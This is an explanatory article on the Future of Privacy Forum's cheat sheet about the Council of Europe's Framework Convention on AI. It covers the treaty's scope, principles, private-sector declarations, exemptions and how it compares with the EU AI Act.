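# The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence

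## What did the Future of Privacy Forum publish, and what is the treaty about?

In June 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data protection and technology policy, published a two-page "cheat sheet" summarising the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that join the treaty undertake to keep the design, development, use and decommissioning of artificial intelligence (AI) systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The organisation adopted the text, no. 225 in its treaty series, on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

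### The think tank and its cheat sheet

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation with offices in Washington, Brussels and Singapore. Its *About* page lists corporate leaders, academics, civil society, regulators and policymakers as the people it brings together. FPF's listed membership rates run from $15,000, for start-ups and non-profits only, to $100,000 or more. Members get briefings, tracking of new laws and, at the top rate, periodic advice on their own products. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) records more than 220 member organisations. It also lists grants from the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy, and support from the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative for work on young people's privacy.

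The organisation has many corporate members, so it is fair to ask whether it is independent. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) denied being "the policy voice of any group of companies" and stated that it keeps complete control over what it publishes, though these are its own assurances. The membership helps to explain the cheat sheet format, which suits a privacy officer who wants to know quickly whether a new treaty applies to their company. The cheat sheet takes no position for or against the treaty.

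Bianca-Ioana Marcu, then Policy Manager for Global Privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), wrote the publication. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Marcu, 2024) has six headings: an overview, the treaty's scope, key terms, general obligations and common principles, the risk-based approach in practice, and international cooperation. Most entries include an article number, so readers can find the provision being summarized. FPF's annual report lists the publication as a "Fact Sheet", under a title ending in "Regulation of AI in Broad Strokes".

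### A treaty of the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and older than it, as GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* points out, and its members include non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. It drafts treaties and each state decides whether to join them, whereas the EU can pass regulations, such as its AI Act, that apply directly in all its member states. The AI treaty also has a narrower subject matter than the AI Act, since it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, as the Council of Europe (2024) notes in the treaty's explanatory report.

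Work on the treaty began in 2019, when a temporary committee of the Council of Europe examined whether a treaty was feasible. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, wrote the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to a European Commission memorandum on EU Monitor. The 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See). Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly then gave its opinion, which it describes as compulsory before the Committee of Ministers, the executive body, can adopt a treaty.

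Stoyanova (2025), a legal scholar at Lund University, reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that negotiators had lowered the treaty's concrete level of protection during the talks. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, argues that restricted participation in the talks weakened the treaty's democratic legitimacy. The presence of 68 observers does not settle that complaint, because observers can attend without having much influence.

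Marcu describes a "framework convention" as an "umbrella document" that sets out principles and objectives and leaves room for stricter, more prescriptive standards in domestic law. The treaty supports this reading, since Article 22 lets states grant wider protection and the preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues.

The same flexibility lets a state do little. Many of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe explains in its report that the drafters chose this phrase so that existing laws could be enough. Administrative guidance and other non-binding measures can also count, and the drafters did not intend to create any new human rights. A government could therefore join, review its existing law and conclude that it need not pass anything new. Hoxtell nevertheless thinks the flexible, technology-neutral design helps make the treaty robust,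 and expects the exemptions to limit the treaty's effect more than the flexibility does.

A government that signs the treaty endorses the text but is not yet bound by its obligations. Ratification is the later, formal act by which the state consents to be bound, often after a vote in parliament. A state (or the EU) that has ratified becomes a "Party" once the treaty is in force. Article 30 of the treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published in its treaty series, requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, so if the fifth ratification arrived on 10 January, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

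Among countries outside the Council of Europe, only the eleven that helped draft the treaty can sign it. Any other, such as India or Brazil, must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited to join, with the agreement of every existing Party. This qualifies the line in Marcu's cheat sheet that the treaty will be open for signature "also to countries not members of the Council of Europe".

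### The seven principles

Articles 7 to 13 contain the seven principles that each Party must build into its own approach to AI, and Marcu lists them in the treaty's order. The drafters kept them general on purpose. The Council of Europe offers examples in its explanatory report, though it does not present that report as an authoritative interpretation. Applied to everyday government work, the examples might come to something like this:

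| Article | Principle | What a government might do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Stop a benefits office from treating claimants as mere data points with no say in how a system affects them |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight | Give an immigration applicant the list of factors that a system took into account; promote labels or watermarks on AI-generated content |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Keep liability rules that make it possible to trace a harmful decision to a person or organisation |
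| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | Check whether the data behind a recruitment system represent the people whom it will assess |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data protection | Apply data protection law to AI systems, with an authority to supervise it |
| 12 | Reliability | Support technical standards and certification for accuracy, security and data quality |
| 13 | Safe innovation | Let a regulator run a "sandbox", where developers test a system under official supervision |

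Marcu's one-sentence versions mostly stay close to the treaty, but they sometimes change the strength of the duty. The clearest case is Article 13, which Marcu renders as "Establish controlled environments for developing, experimenting and testing AI systems". This reads as an instruction to set them up, but under the treaty each Party "is called upon to enable, as appropriate, the establishment of" such environments. The treaty's wording is weaker because the other six principles use "shall" instead of "called upon", and because a state can enable a sandbox without creating one. The explanatory report also mentions special guidance and no-action letters (a regulator's written assurance that it will not take enforcement action) as other ways to achieve the same end. It would be hard to fault a Party that had no sandbox, but a company that relied on the cheat sheet might expect to find one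 in every Party.

The summary also differs from the treaty in smaller ways. Under Article 12, a Party takes measures to promote reliability "as appropriate", but the summary omits that qualifier. Article 10 requires measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality, while Marcu writes only "Ensure".

The cheat sheet also understates the treaty in places. It leaves out the second paragraph of Article 10, in which each Party undertakes to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. According to the explanatory report, that paragraph extends the duty beyond banning unequal treatment to addressing structural and historical disadvantage. The summary of Article 8 also omits the identification of AI-generated content, which is the article's most specific provision and probably the part a technology company would most want to know about.

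### Remedies and national oversight

The cheat sheet omits Articles 14 and 15, which concern people affected by AI systems. Suppose a city refuses someone a housing benefit after an AI system scores the application. Article 14 requires the state to have measures in place so that the city documents the relevant information about the system and gives it to bodies authorized to see it and, where appropriate, to the applicant. The information must be sufficient for the applicant to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". The applicant must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

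Article 15 adds procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights. The Council of Europe gives the example of human review before or after a decision. Under the article's second paragraph, states must seek to ensure, as the context requires, that people interacting directly with an AI system know they are not dealing with a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably need such a notice.

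The general duty to offer remedies requires no more than a state's existing international obligations do, so for a country under the European Convention on Human Rights the main addition is the information people need to make a workable complaint. Each Party also decides for itself which systems have a "significant" effect and when a system has "substantially informed" a decision. If the state in the housing example read either term narrowly, the applicant could end up with much less protection.

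The cheat sheet also omits Article 26, on national oversight. This article requires every Party to establish or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty, and to ensure that it works independently and impartially and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A Party can designate an existing body, such as a data protection authority or a human rights institution. This duty is more specific than the principle of oversight in Article 8, which can take the form of audits, ethical guidelines or certification programmes.

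A two-page document has to leave things out, and what it leaves out depends partly on its audience. The Council of Europe's short web summary of the treaty has a separate heading for remedies and safeguards, but it does not mention the national oversight bodies either. Both subjects matter in practice to FPF's corporate readers, because the company that built an AI system often has to provide the documentation that a person can use to contest a decision, and a national oversight body may ask for it.

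### International cooperation

The cheat sheet ends with two forms of cooperation between states. One is the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the Parties (Article 23). They are to consult periodically on problems in applying the treaty, make recommendations on its interpretation, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. The Conference can also hold public hearings. Article 23 gives it no power to penalise a state that fails to comply and no procedure for complaints from individuals, so its influence will depend largely on discussion and on what states report about themselves. Article 24, which the cheat sheet does not mention, requires each Party to report within two years of joining and periodically after that.

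The other form, in Marcu's account of Article 25, is helping states outside the treaty to act consistently with it and eventually join. The treaty only encourages Parties to give this help, but they "shall" cooperate to realise the treaty's purpose and "shall, as appropriate," exchange information about AI developments with significant effects on human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks found in research or in the private sector. The article sets no timetable for these exchanges. The Conference has a deadline only for its own rules of procedure, which will govern the format of the national reports. It must adopt these rules by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force.

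## Does the treaty bind private companies?

The treaty places its obligations on states, so a company cannot breach it. Stoyanova contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which regulates companies directly. The treaty affects companies through the laws, contract terms and guidance that a Party uses to carry it out. How much a Party must do depends on whom the company works for, and Marcu's cheat sheet explains this only for companies that work for a government.

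Under the heading "Private sector application", Marcu gives two conditions that a company must meet for the treaty to apply to it. First, it must be established in a state that is a Party, or develop or deploy AI products and services there. Second, it must design, develop or deploy AI systems on behalf of that state's public authorities. A software firm that scores benefit claims for a city council would meet both conditions if the country were a Party. A bank that scores its own customers for loans would fail the second, so its lawyers would conclude from the cheat sheet that the treaty does not apply to the bank.

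### What Article 3(1) requires

Article 3(1) first limits the treaty to AI activities that have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The cheat sheet does not mention this restriction. A spam filter would rarely qualify, but a loan-scoring system easily could. The article then divides these activities between two points.

Point (a) requires each Party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. The Council of Europe defines "public authority" in its explanatory report as any public body, from a municipality to a supranational organisation, and any private person exercising official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates a responsibility to it or directs it to act, for example under a contract. Stoyanova expects disputes about which companies fall into this category. A firm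 that screens visa applications for a ministry clearly does, but it is less clear whether a firm that sells the ministry a standard transcription tool does too. The report's mention of public procurement suggests that it may.

Marcu's summary of point (a) is sound. The first of its two conditions is an addition, since Article 3 does not mention where a company is established. The addition is fairly harmless because a company that works for a Party's authorities will nearly always be active in that country.

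Point (b) covers all other private actors. Each Party "shall address risks and impacts" arising from their AI activities, in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Council of Europe text, a Party can do this by applying Chapters II to VI to private actors or by taking "other appropriate measures". Those chapters include the seven principles, the remedies and the rules on risk management. The Party must declare its choice to the Council of Europe's Secretary General when it signs or ratifies the treaty. It may amend the declaration at any time, and nothing in the article prevents it from switching from the first option to the second.

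According to the explanatory report, point (b) binds every Party, and a government must do more than acknowledge that a risk exists. Under the report, the government need not pass a law and may use voluntary measures. *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that observed the talks, warns that "other appropriate measures" could mean non-binding codes or self-regulation. Under Article 3, however, a Party may not use point (b) to limit its existing international human rights obligations. Each Party must also cover both points in its reports to the Conference of the Parties, which is to consider the effects of the declarations. A government that chose other measures and then took none would have to explain this to the other Parties.

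The cheat sheet describes point (a) but leaves out point (b), including the duty to make a declaration. The bank's lawyers would therefore not know that they should look up the declaration of every Party in which the bank operates, because some of those states may have chosen to apply all the principles to private companies. They would also miss the chance to lobby or comment while a government was still deciding. Marcu could not have reported any declarations in June 2024, when none existed, but the clause was already in the adopted text. Lack of space is not much of an excuse either, because the American Society of International Law (ASIL) covered the states' discretion over private actors in part of a sentence in its own short summary.

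### Three declarations and one hiring tool

By the end of June 2026 the Council of Europe had received three declarations on private actors:

- Norway declared on signing, in September 2024, that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" of Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine declared on signing, in May 2025, that it would take "other appropriate measures". It did not name any.
- The EU declared on ratifying, in May 2026, that it would apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act. It added that other EU law might also contribute.

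The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had made no such declaration. Verdragenbank's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the treaty's page in the Dutch government's register, records that Albania also signed without one in June 2026. All of them can wait until they ratify the treaty to make a declaration.

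Suppose that a supermarket chain uses an AI tool to rank job applicants and has no government contracts. On Marcu's two conditions, the treaty has no bearing on the chain. Yet the explanatory report names staff recruitment among the uses of AI whose effects governments should consider, and a tool that marks down women or disabled applicants could plainly interfere with their rights. The chain therefore falls under point (b), and what follows depends on where it is hiring. (The example assumes that the treaty is in force for each of the three.)

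In Norway, the government would need measures that cover the chain's use of the tool under each relevant chapter. For instance, rejected applicants would need enough information to contest a decision that the tool had substantially informed. The measures would also have to provide for identifying and reducing the risk of discrimination. The chain would still answer to Norwegian law, not to the treaty. If Norway concluded that its existing equality and data protection laws already did all this, the chain might notice no change.

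Ukraine would have to address the same risk of discrimination but could choose how. It might enforce its existing employment law more strictly, issue guidance to employers or encourage an industry code, since the explanatory report lists industry agreements among the possible measures. An applicant in Kyiv could not rely on the declaration to get information about the ranking. Ukraine's other human rights obligations, including those under the European Convention on Human Rights, would still apply.

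In the EU, the chain would follow the AI Act's rules on recruitment tools, which apply whether or not the EU joins the treaty. The EU's declaration adds no new obligations for the chain. It is also worded more narrowly than Norway's, referring to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems but not to design, development or decommissioning. This difference may be small in practice, because rules on what a company can sell also affect how it designs the product.

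Stoyanova finds the two options under point (b) hard to tell apart, and the example partly supports this, since existing law might satisfy either. The difference would matter mainly when governments report to the Conference of the Parties. Norway has accepted a list of specific duties, so other Parties could ask what it has done about each one, while Ukraine has accepted one general duty, which is much easier to claim to have met.

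### How the clause came about

Stoyanova shows that the first drafts, from June 2022 and February 2023, applied directly to both public and private actors and used the terms "AI provider" and "AI user", which could include companies. The negotiators removed these terms and the direct application to private actors in the July 2023 draft.

They still had not agreed on a replacement that December, when the Council of Europe published a draft with three versions of the clause. Option A applied the treaty to all relevant AI activities, whoever carried them out. Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and asked each Party to take "appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C had the same broad scope as Option A, but added that governments would address the risks from private entities "progressively". The final clause has the structure of Option B. Its duty to address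 "risks and impacts" resembles Option C, but omits the word "progressively", which could have justified delay. None of the three options included the final clause's requirement to make a declaration.

The United States led the resistance to covering companies. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a law firm's briefing from early 2024, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved in the talks, attributes the American position largely to domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration had little authority of its own over private companies. The administration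 could accept rules for companies working on behalf of public agencies, because existing law and policy already allowed them.

The European Commission wanted an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. It argued that leaving companies out would undermine the treaty's effectiveness. This position was fairly easy for the EU to take, since the AI Act was going to regulate companies in its market anyway. But not all its member states were prepared to insist on it. According to Hoxtell, Germany, France, Spain and several others thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text.

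Civil society groups did not want the treaty's coverage of private companies to be optional. AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), dated 5 March, called on the negotiators to "equally cover the public and private sectors", on the grounds that private companies largely provide AI systems and often use them. In an AlgorithmWatch press release, Angela Müller warned of "a blank check for Big Tech". Companies including Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part in the negotiations, but Hoxtell found that business representatives limited their input once they saw that the treaty would not create direct obligations for them. Their attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after the draft of July 2023.

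Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed and let the United States sign without openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. Chapters II to VI are opt-in because they apply to other private actors only if a Party chooses to apply them, but no Party can decline the duty to address private-sector risks. The Commission also won a requirement that each Party declare its approach.

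### A loophole, or the price of wide membership?

The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly objected to the compromise in a unanimous opinion. It argued that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, and that treating them differently "creates a significant loophole". It called on all member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify. So far, Norway is the only member state to declare that it will. The Assembly also hoped that reporting and peer pressure would strengthen the treaty over time. The explanatory report expresses this hope more mildly, saying that the drafters expect governments' approaches to "develop over time".

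Other critics made similar points. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had representatives in the EU's negotiating delegation, called the text a "missed opportunity", according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe's AI treaty*. In *The Forum welcomes the first ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024), the Forum on Information and Democracy welcomed the general approach but regretted that the treaty did not cover the private sector automatically. Hoxtell counts the treatment of companies among the exemptions likely to weaken the treaty, and also sees a risk that standards will differ between countries. In the hiring example, the same supermarket chain could use the same tool under quite different conditions in Oslo and Kyiv.

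The main defence of the compromise is that a stricter treaty would have had fewer members. According to Hoxtell, European negotiators accepted a more flexible text to make the treaty more global, knowing that it would not weaken the AI Act. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* likewise argued that the treaty would have less power and reach without the United States, Canada and Japan. Global Partners Digital was dissatisfied with the outcome but thought it "undoubtedly better" than leaving the private sector out entirely.

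This defence has only partly held up. All five governments that had threatened to stay away did sign, but by the end of June 2026 none had ratified, so the treaty did not yet oblige them to do anything about private companies. If the United States never ratifies, the critics will have a strong case that the negotiators gained very little by giving up automatic coverage of companies to bring these governments in. Even then, the clause might make it easier for other governments with little AI legislation to join, so it is too early to call the concession a failure.

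### National security, research and defence

The cheat sheet is more complete on the treaty's exemptions. Under "Not within the scope", Marcu lists national security, research and development, and national defence, and adds that in "such instances, international law and human rights obligations must still be respected". This is true of international law in general, because a state's other obligations still apply where this treaty does not. But it is too broad as a summary of Article 3, where only the paragraph on national security contains a human rights condition.

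Under that paragraph, Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests. A Party may still apply it to those activities, although Marcu writes that it "does not apply" to them. The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions and processes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies, since the explanatory report states that the type of entity makes no difference.

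The explanatory report also limits the exemption. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers "dual use" systems when someone intends to use them for purposes other than national security. If a company supplied the same facial recognition system to a counter-intelligence service and to detectives investigating burglaries, the treaty would normally cover only the detectives' use.

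The exemption grew somewhat wider during the talks. Three of the four versions in the December 2023 draft referred to "essential" national security interests and exempted activities only "if" they complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with the softer "with the understanding that". The two main negotiators, the US and the European Commission, had also swapped roles on this issue. Hoxtell reports that US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to stop governments with poor human rights records from joining while keeping their security services exempt. The Commission had no mandate from the EU's member states to agree.

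Article 3(3) exempts research on AI systems "not yet made available for use". Marcu writes "not yet made available for public use", which makes the exemption sound broader than it is. If a company gave an internal tool only to its own staff, the tool would be available for use but not for public use, so the cheat sheet would wrongly suggest that research on it was exempt.

The cheat sheet also omits that the research exemption does not apply when "testing or similar activities" have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer testing a hiring tool on invented CVs would probably stay within the exemption, but probably not if the prototype influenced which real applicants got an interview. The exemption also effectively ends when a system reaches users. According to the explanatory report, such systems should in principle comply with the treaty, "including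 in regard to their design and development". A developer who kept no records during the research stage might struggle to show compliance later.

Article 3(3) has no human rights condition of its own. Only the explanatory report states that exempt research should still follow human rights law, domestic law and recognised ethical standards.

National defence has the simplest exemption, because Article 3(4) places matters relating to it outside the treaty without conditions. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. They noted in the explanatory report that international law may still cover military AI. The Parliamentary Assembly had proposed letting states limit the treaty for security or defence reasons only where their activities complied with human rights law. The adopted text has no such requirement for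 defence, so anyone who objected to a military AI system on human rights grounds would have to rely on other law.

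## How does the treaty compare with the EU AI Act?

The treaty and the AI Act define artificial intelligence in nearly the same words, and both demand more where the risk is greater. But the treaty requires governments to have suitable measures in place and leaves most of the detail to them. The AI Act sets detailed rules for the companies and public bodies that build and use AI systems, and authorities can fine those that break them. Marcu's cheat sheet notes the shared definition and calls the treaty's approach "risk-based", a label more familiar from the AI Act, so a reader could easily expect the two to work the same way.

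### The definition of an AI system

Article 2 of the treaty defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system does this for explicit or implicit objectives, and its outputs may influence physical or virtual environments. The article adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

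The drafters took this wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which had revised its definition in November 2023. The Council of Europe explains in its report on the treaty that they wanted governments to use the same terms in different laws. It also contrasts AI with simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. A benefits program that adds up fixed points for income and family size would therefore probably fall outside the definition. A model that has learned from past cases to identify claims that are likely to be fraudulent would be covered.

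Marcu writes that the definition aligns the treaty with the AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Colorado AI Act. This is right for the AI Act, and Stoyanova reads the two definitions in the same way. The AI Act mentions autonomy in its definition, while the treaty mentions it in a separate sentence, but it is hard to think of a system that only one of them would cover. The match with the executive order was looser because the order used an older definition from a US statute, which referred to "human-defined objectives".

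The two American comparisons also soon became outdated. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. That August, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its law from February to June 2026.

A common definition is still useful because a company can draw up one list of its AI systems for several countries, but the definition does not determine what the company must do about those systems.

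### What "risk-based" means in the treaty

Under Article 1, a Party's measures must be "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on how severe and how probable the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law would be. A government can ask very little of a tool that recommends library books and a great deal of one that helps to decide asylum claims. Article 16 applies the same idea to risk management. Its second paragraph sets out seven requirements for a Party's measures, all of which Marcu lists:

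- Context: the measures take account of where and for what purpose people will use the system.
- Severity and probability: they take account of how bad the effects could be and how likely. The explanatory report adds how long the effects would last and whether anyone could reverse them.
- Affected people's views: they consider, where appropriate, the perspectives of those whose rights are at stake. The report also mentions outside technical experts and civil society.
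- Repetition: they apply again and again over the system's lifecycle, since both the system and its surroundings change.
- Monitoring: they include a watch for risks and adverse impacts.
- Documentation: they include a record of the risks, the impacts and the way of managing them, which may extend to public reporting of harm.
- Testing: they require tests, where appropriate, before first use and after significant changes. Independent auditors may get access to parts of the system for this purpose.

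Marcu's version of the last item omits "where appropriate", so a developer might conclude that every Party requires every system to be tested before release. The list also does not make clear that states must adopt or maintain the measures in each item, and can decide whether a regulator, a ministry or the developer carries them out.

The treaty has no fixed classes of risk, though its first draft did. Stoyanova found three levels in the draft of June 2022: "significant" risk, "unacceptable" risk that would lead to a ban only if nothing else could reduce it, and unacceptable risk that would lead directly to a ban. The next draft had none of them. The negotiations were confidential, so the reasons are not known. The explanatory report allows a Party to create its own risk categories, so the AI Act's method is one acceptable way to carry out the treaty.

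### How the AI Act is built

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. It prohibits some practices and classes two groups of systems as "high-risk". The first is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I). The second is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses (Annex III), which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Chatbots and image generators have lighter transparency rules, general-purpose AI models have their own rules, and most other systems face few specific duties.

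The Act's duties fall directly on "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and on "deployers", who use it in their work. A public authority can be either, or both if it builds its own system. Under Article 99, the maximum fine for a company that engages in a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

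The Council of Europe treaty has no counterpart to any of this and contains no fines. Article 29 requires Parties that disagree about how to apply the treaty to negotiate or use other peaceful means. The recommendations of the Conference of the Parties are not legally binding.

### Bans and moratoria

The treaty and the AI Act differ most on the most harmful uses of AI. Article 5 of the Act originally prohibited eight practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school (with narrow exceptions) and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two more bans, one on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that sells a general image generator can breach either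 ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

Article 16(4) of the treaty requires a Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The article does not ban any use itself. The Party decides whether a use is incompatible and whether a ban is the right response, so Stoyanova describes the duty as procedural. A government that never found a use incompatible would never have to consider a ban, and other Parties would find it difficult to show that it had broken the treaty.

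The explanatory report also encourages restraint. It reserves bans for "unacceptable" risks, suggests looking first for ways to reduce the risk, and recommends regular reviews so that a government can lift a ban later. It notes that public consultation is important. The cheat sheet does not mention Article 16(4), although a company would want to know that a Party might prohibit its product.

The clause may still be useful because it gives campaigners and other Parties a reason to ask a government which uses of AI it has examined. The EU could cite its two new prohibitions as an example of such an assessment.

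### A system that scores welfare claimants

Suppose a city buys an AI system that scores applications for housing benefit, and officials investigate or refuse those with the worst scores. The treaty's explanatory report lists the distribution of welfare benefits as one of the uses whose effects governments should consider.

The first case is a city in a non-EU country where the treaty is in force. Because the city is a public authority, the treaty applies in full and also covers the vendor's work for the city. The national government must have measures that require someone to assess the risks, consider claimants' views where appropriate, keep records and watch for harm after the launch. It could pass a law that gives these tasks to the city, or rely on an existing data protection law and a circular to local authorities. The treaty has no rules on how accurate the scores must be or what the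 vendor must hand over to the city.

The country's own oversight mechanism would check compliance, and the government would report on its measures to the Conference of the Parties. If the city never assessed the system and it wrongly marked down single mothers, a claimant could complain to a national authority and use whatever remedies national law provides, but could not bring a case under the treaty. Another Party could raise the matter with the government, but neither the city nor the vendor would face a penalty under the treaty.

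Annex III of the AI Act expressly lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. If the city were in the EU and the Act's high-risk rules applied, the vendor, as provider, would have to run a risk management process, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. It would also have to assess the system against these requirements before selling it. The vendor could do this itself, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessor.

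The city, as deployer, has separate duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to trained staff, keep the logs, tell claimants that it is using the system, and assess the effect on their fundamental rights before first use. A claimant can ask the city to explain the system's role in a decision.

A national market surveillance authority checks both the vendor and the city. It can demand documents, order corrections and have the system withdrawn from the market. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality commission, can also obtain the documentation, which they request through that authority under the 2026 amendment. The vendor risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The city may face no such fine, because each member state decides how far authorities can fine public bodies.

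If the score used claimants' behaviour in unrelated parts of their lives and led to worse treatment, it could also count as social scoring, which the AI Act prohibits. The vendor would then have to stop selling the system for that purpose, even if it had documented the risks well. Under the treaty, the government would have to consider a ban only if it regarded the practice as incompatible with human rights.

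### Are general duties weaker?

In this example, the AI Act looks much stronger than the treaty, but Stoyanova argues that the absence of risk classes in the treaty "does not necessarily imply less robust obligations", because providers can avoid the AI Act's high-risk class. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes this where the system only performs "a narrow procedural task", improves the result of work a person has already done, detects patterns in earlier decisions or does preparatory work for an assessment.

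Stoyanova finds these exceptions ambiguous. It is unclear, for instance, how anyone would show that the risk comes from the system and not from the official who makes the final decision. The European Commission was due to issue guidance by February 2026, but its guidelines were still in draft that July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

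The welfare system would almost certainly not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as scoring claimants would. But a simpler tool that only checked whether claim forms were complete might qualify. If it wrongly rejected forms, people could lose their benefits without the high-risk rules applying. The provider would still have to document why it considered the tool safe and register it in an EU database. Under the treaty, the government would have to address the risk whatever the tool's class, so Stoyanova's argument has some force here.

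The argument is weaker on remedies. The treaty's duties to give people information and procedural safeguards apply only to systems with a "significant" effect on human rights, and Stoyanova accepts that this raises the same problem as the AI Act's exception. Her comparison also leaves out the AI Act's prohibitions. A determined government could build strong protection on the treaty's general duties, but elsewhere a claimant would have much less to rely on than one covered by the AI Act.

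### Reading the two together

Stoyanova proposes that lawyers use the treaty and the AI Act to interpret each other. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules for reading treaties, allows them to consider other relevant rules that apply between the parties, and she counts the AI Act among these. For example, a Party unsure what "documentation" should contain under Article 16 of the treaty could look at the AI Act's detailed requirements. But a country such as Japan is not bound by the AI Act and could reasonably object if others used EU law to define its duties.

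The treaty's own influence on human rights law may matter more. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties, and when Stoyanova wrote, it had not yet ruled on harm from an AI system. She expects the treaty's principles to help the court and national authorities work out what existing human rights require.

GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 policy brief by Hoxtell, arranges the instruments in three tiers. The treaty supplies the principles. A risk-management tool such as HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing AI's impact on human rights that accompanies the treaty, guides legislation. Laws such as the AI Act then turn the principles into enforceable rules. This fairly describes the EU's position, but a Party without an equivalent of the AI Act would lack the tier that makes the principles enforceable.

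### Meeting the treaty through the AI Act

The member states' ministers approved the treaty in April 2026 through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). Under the decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law, so it does not plan a separate law. The decision states that the scope and content of the treaty and the Act "coincide to a large extent". The decision's private-sector declaration also relies on the Act.

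Richard Sentinella goes further in *Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI and its global implications*, an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. He writes that the AI Act "goes above and beyond" the treaty and that companies in the EU will therefore face no additional burden. That seems right about the detail of the rules, but the treaty is broader in places. For instance, its explanatory report mentions targeted advertising and algorithmic content selection, which the AI Act does not generally treat as high-risk. The EU would have to cover these through other laws that the decision lists, such as the Digital Services Act and the rules on political advertising.

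Three months after the decision, the EU changed the AI Act's timetable. Technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their authorities, so the amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The prohibitions already in force were unaffected, as the law firm briefing Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out. The main dates are now:

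| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new prohibitions | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including welfare scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

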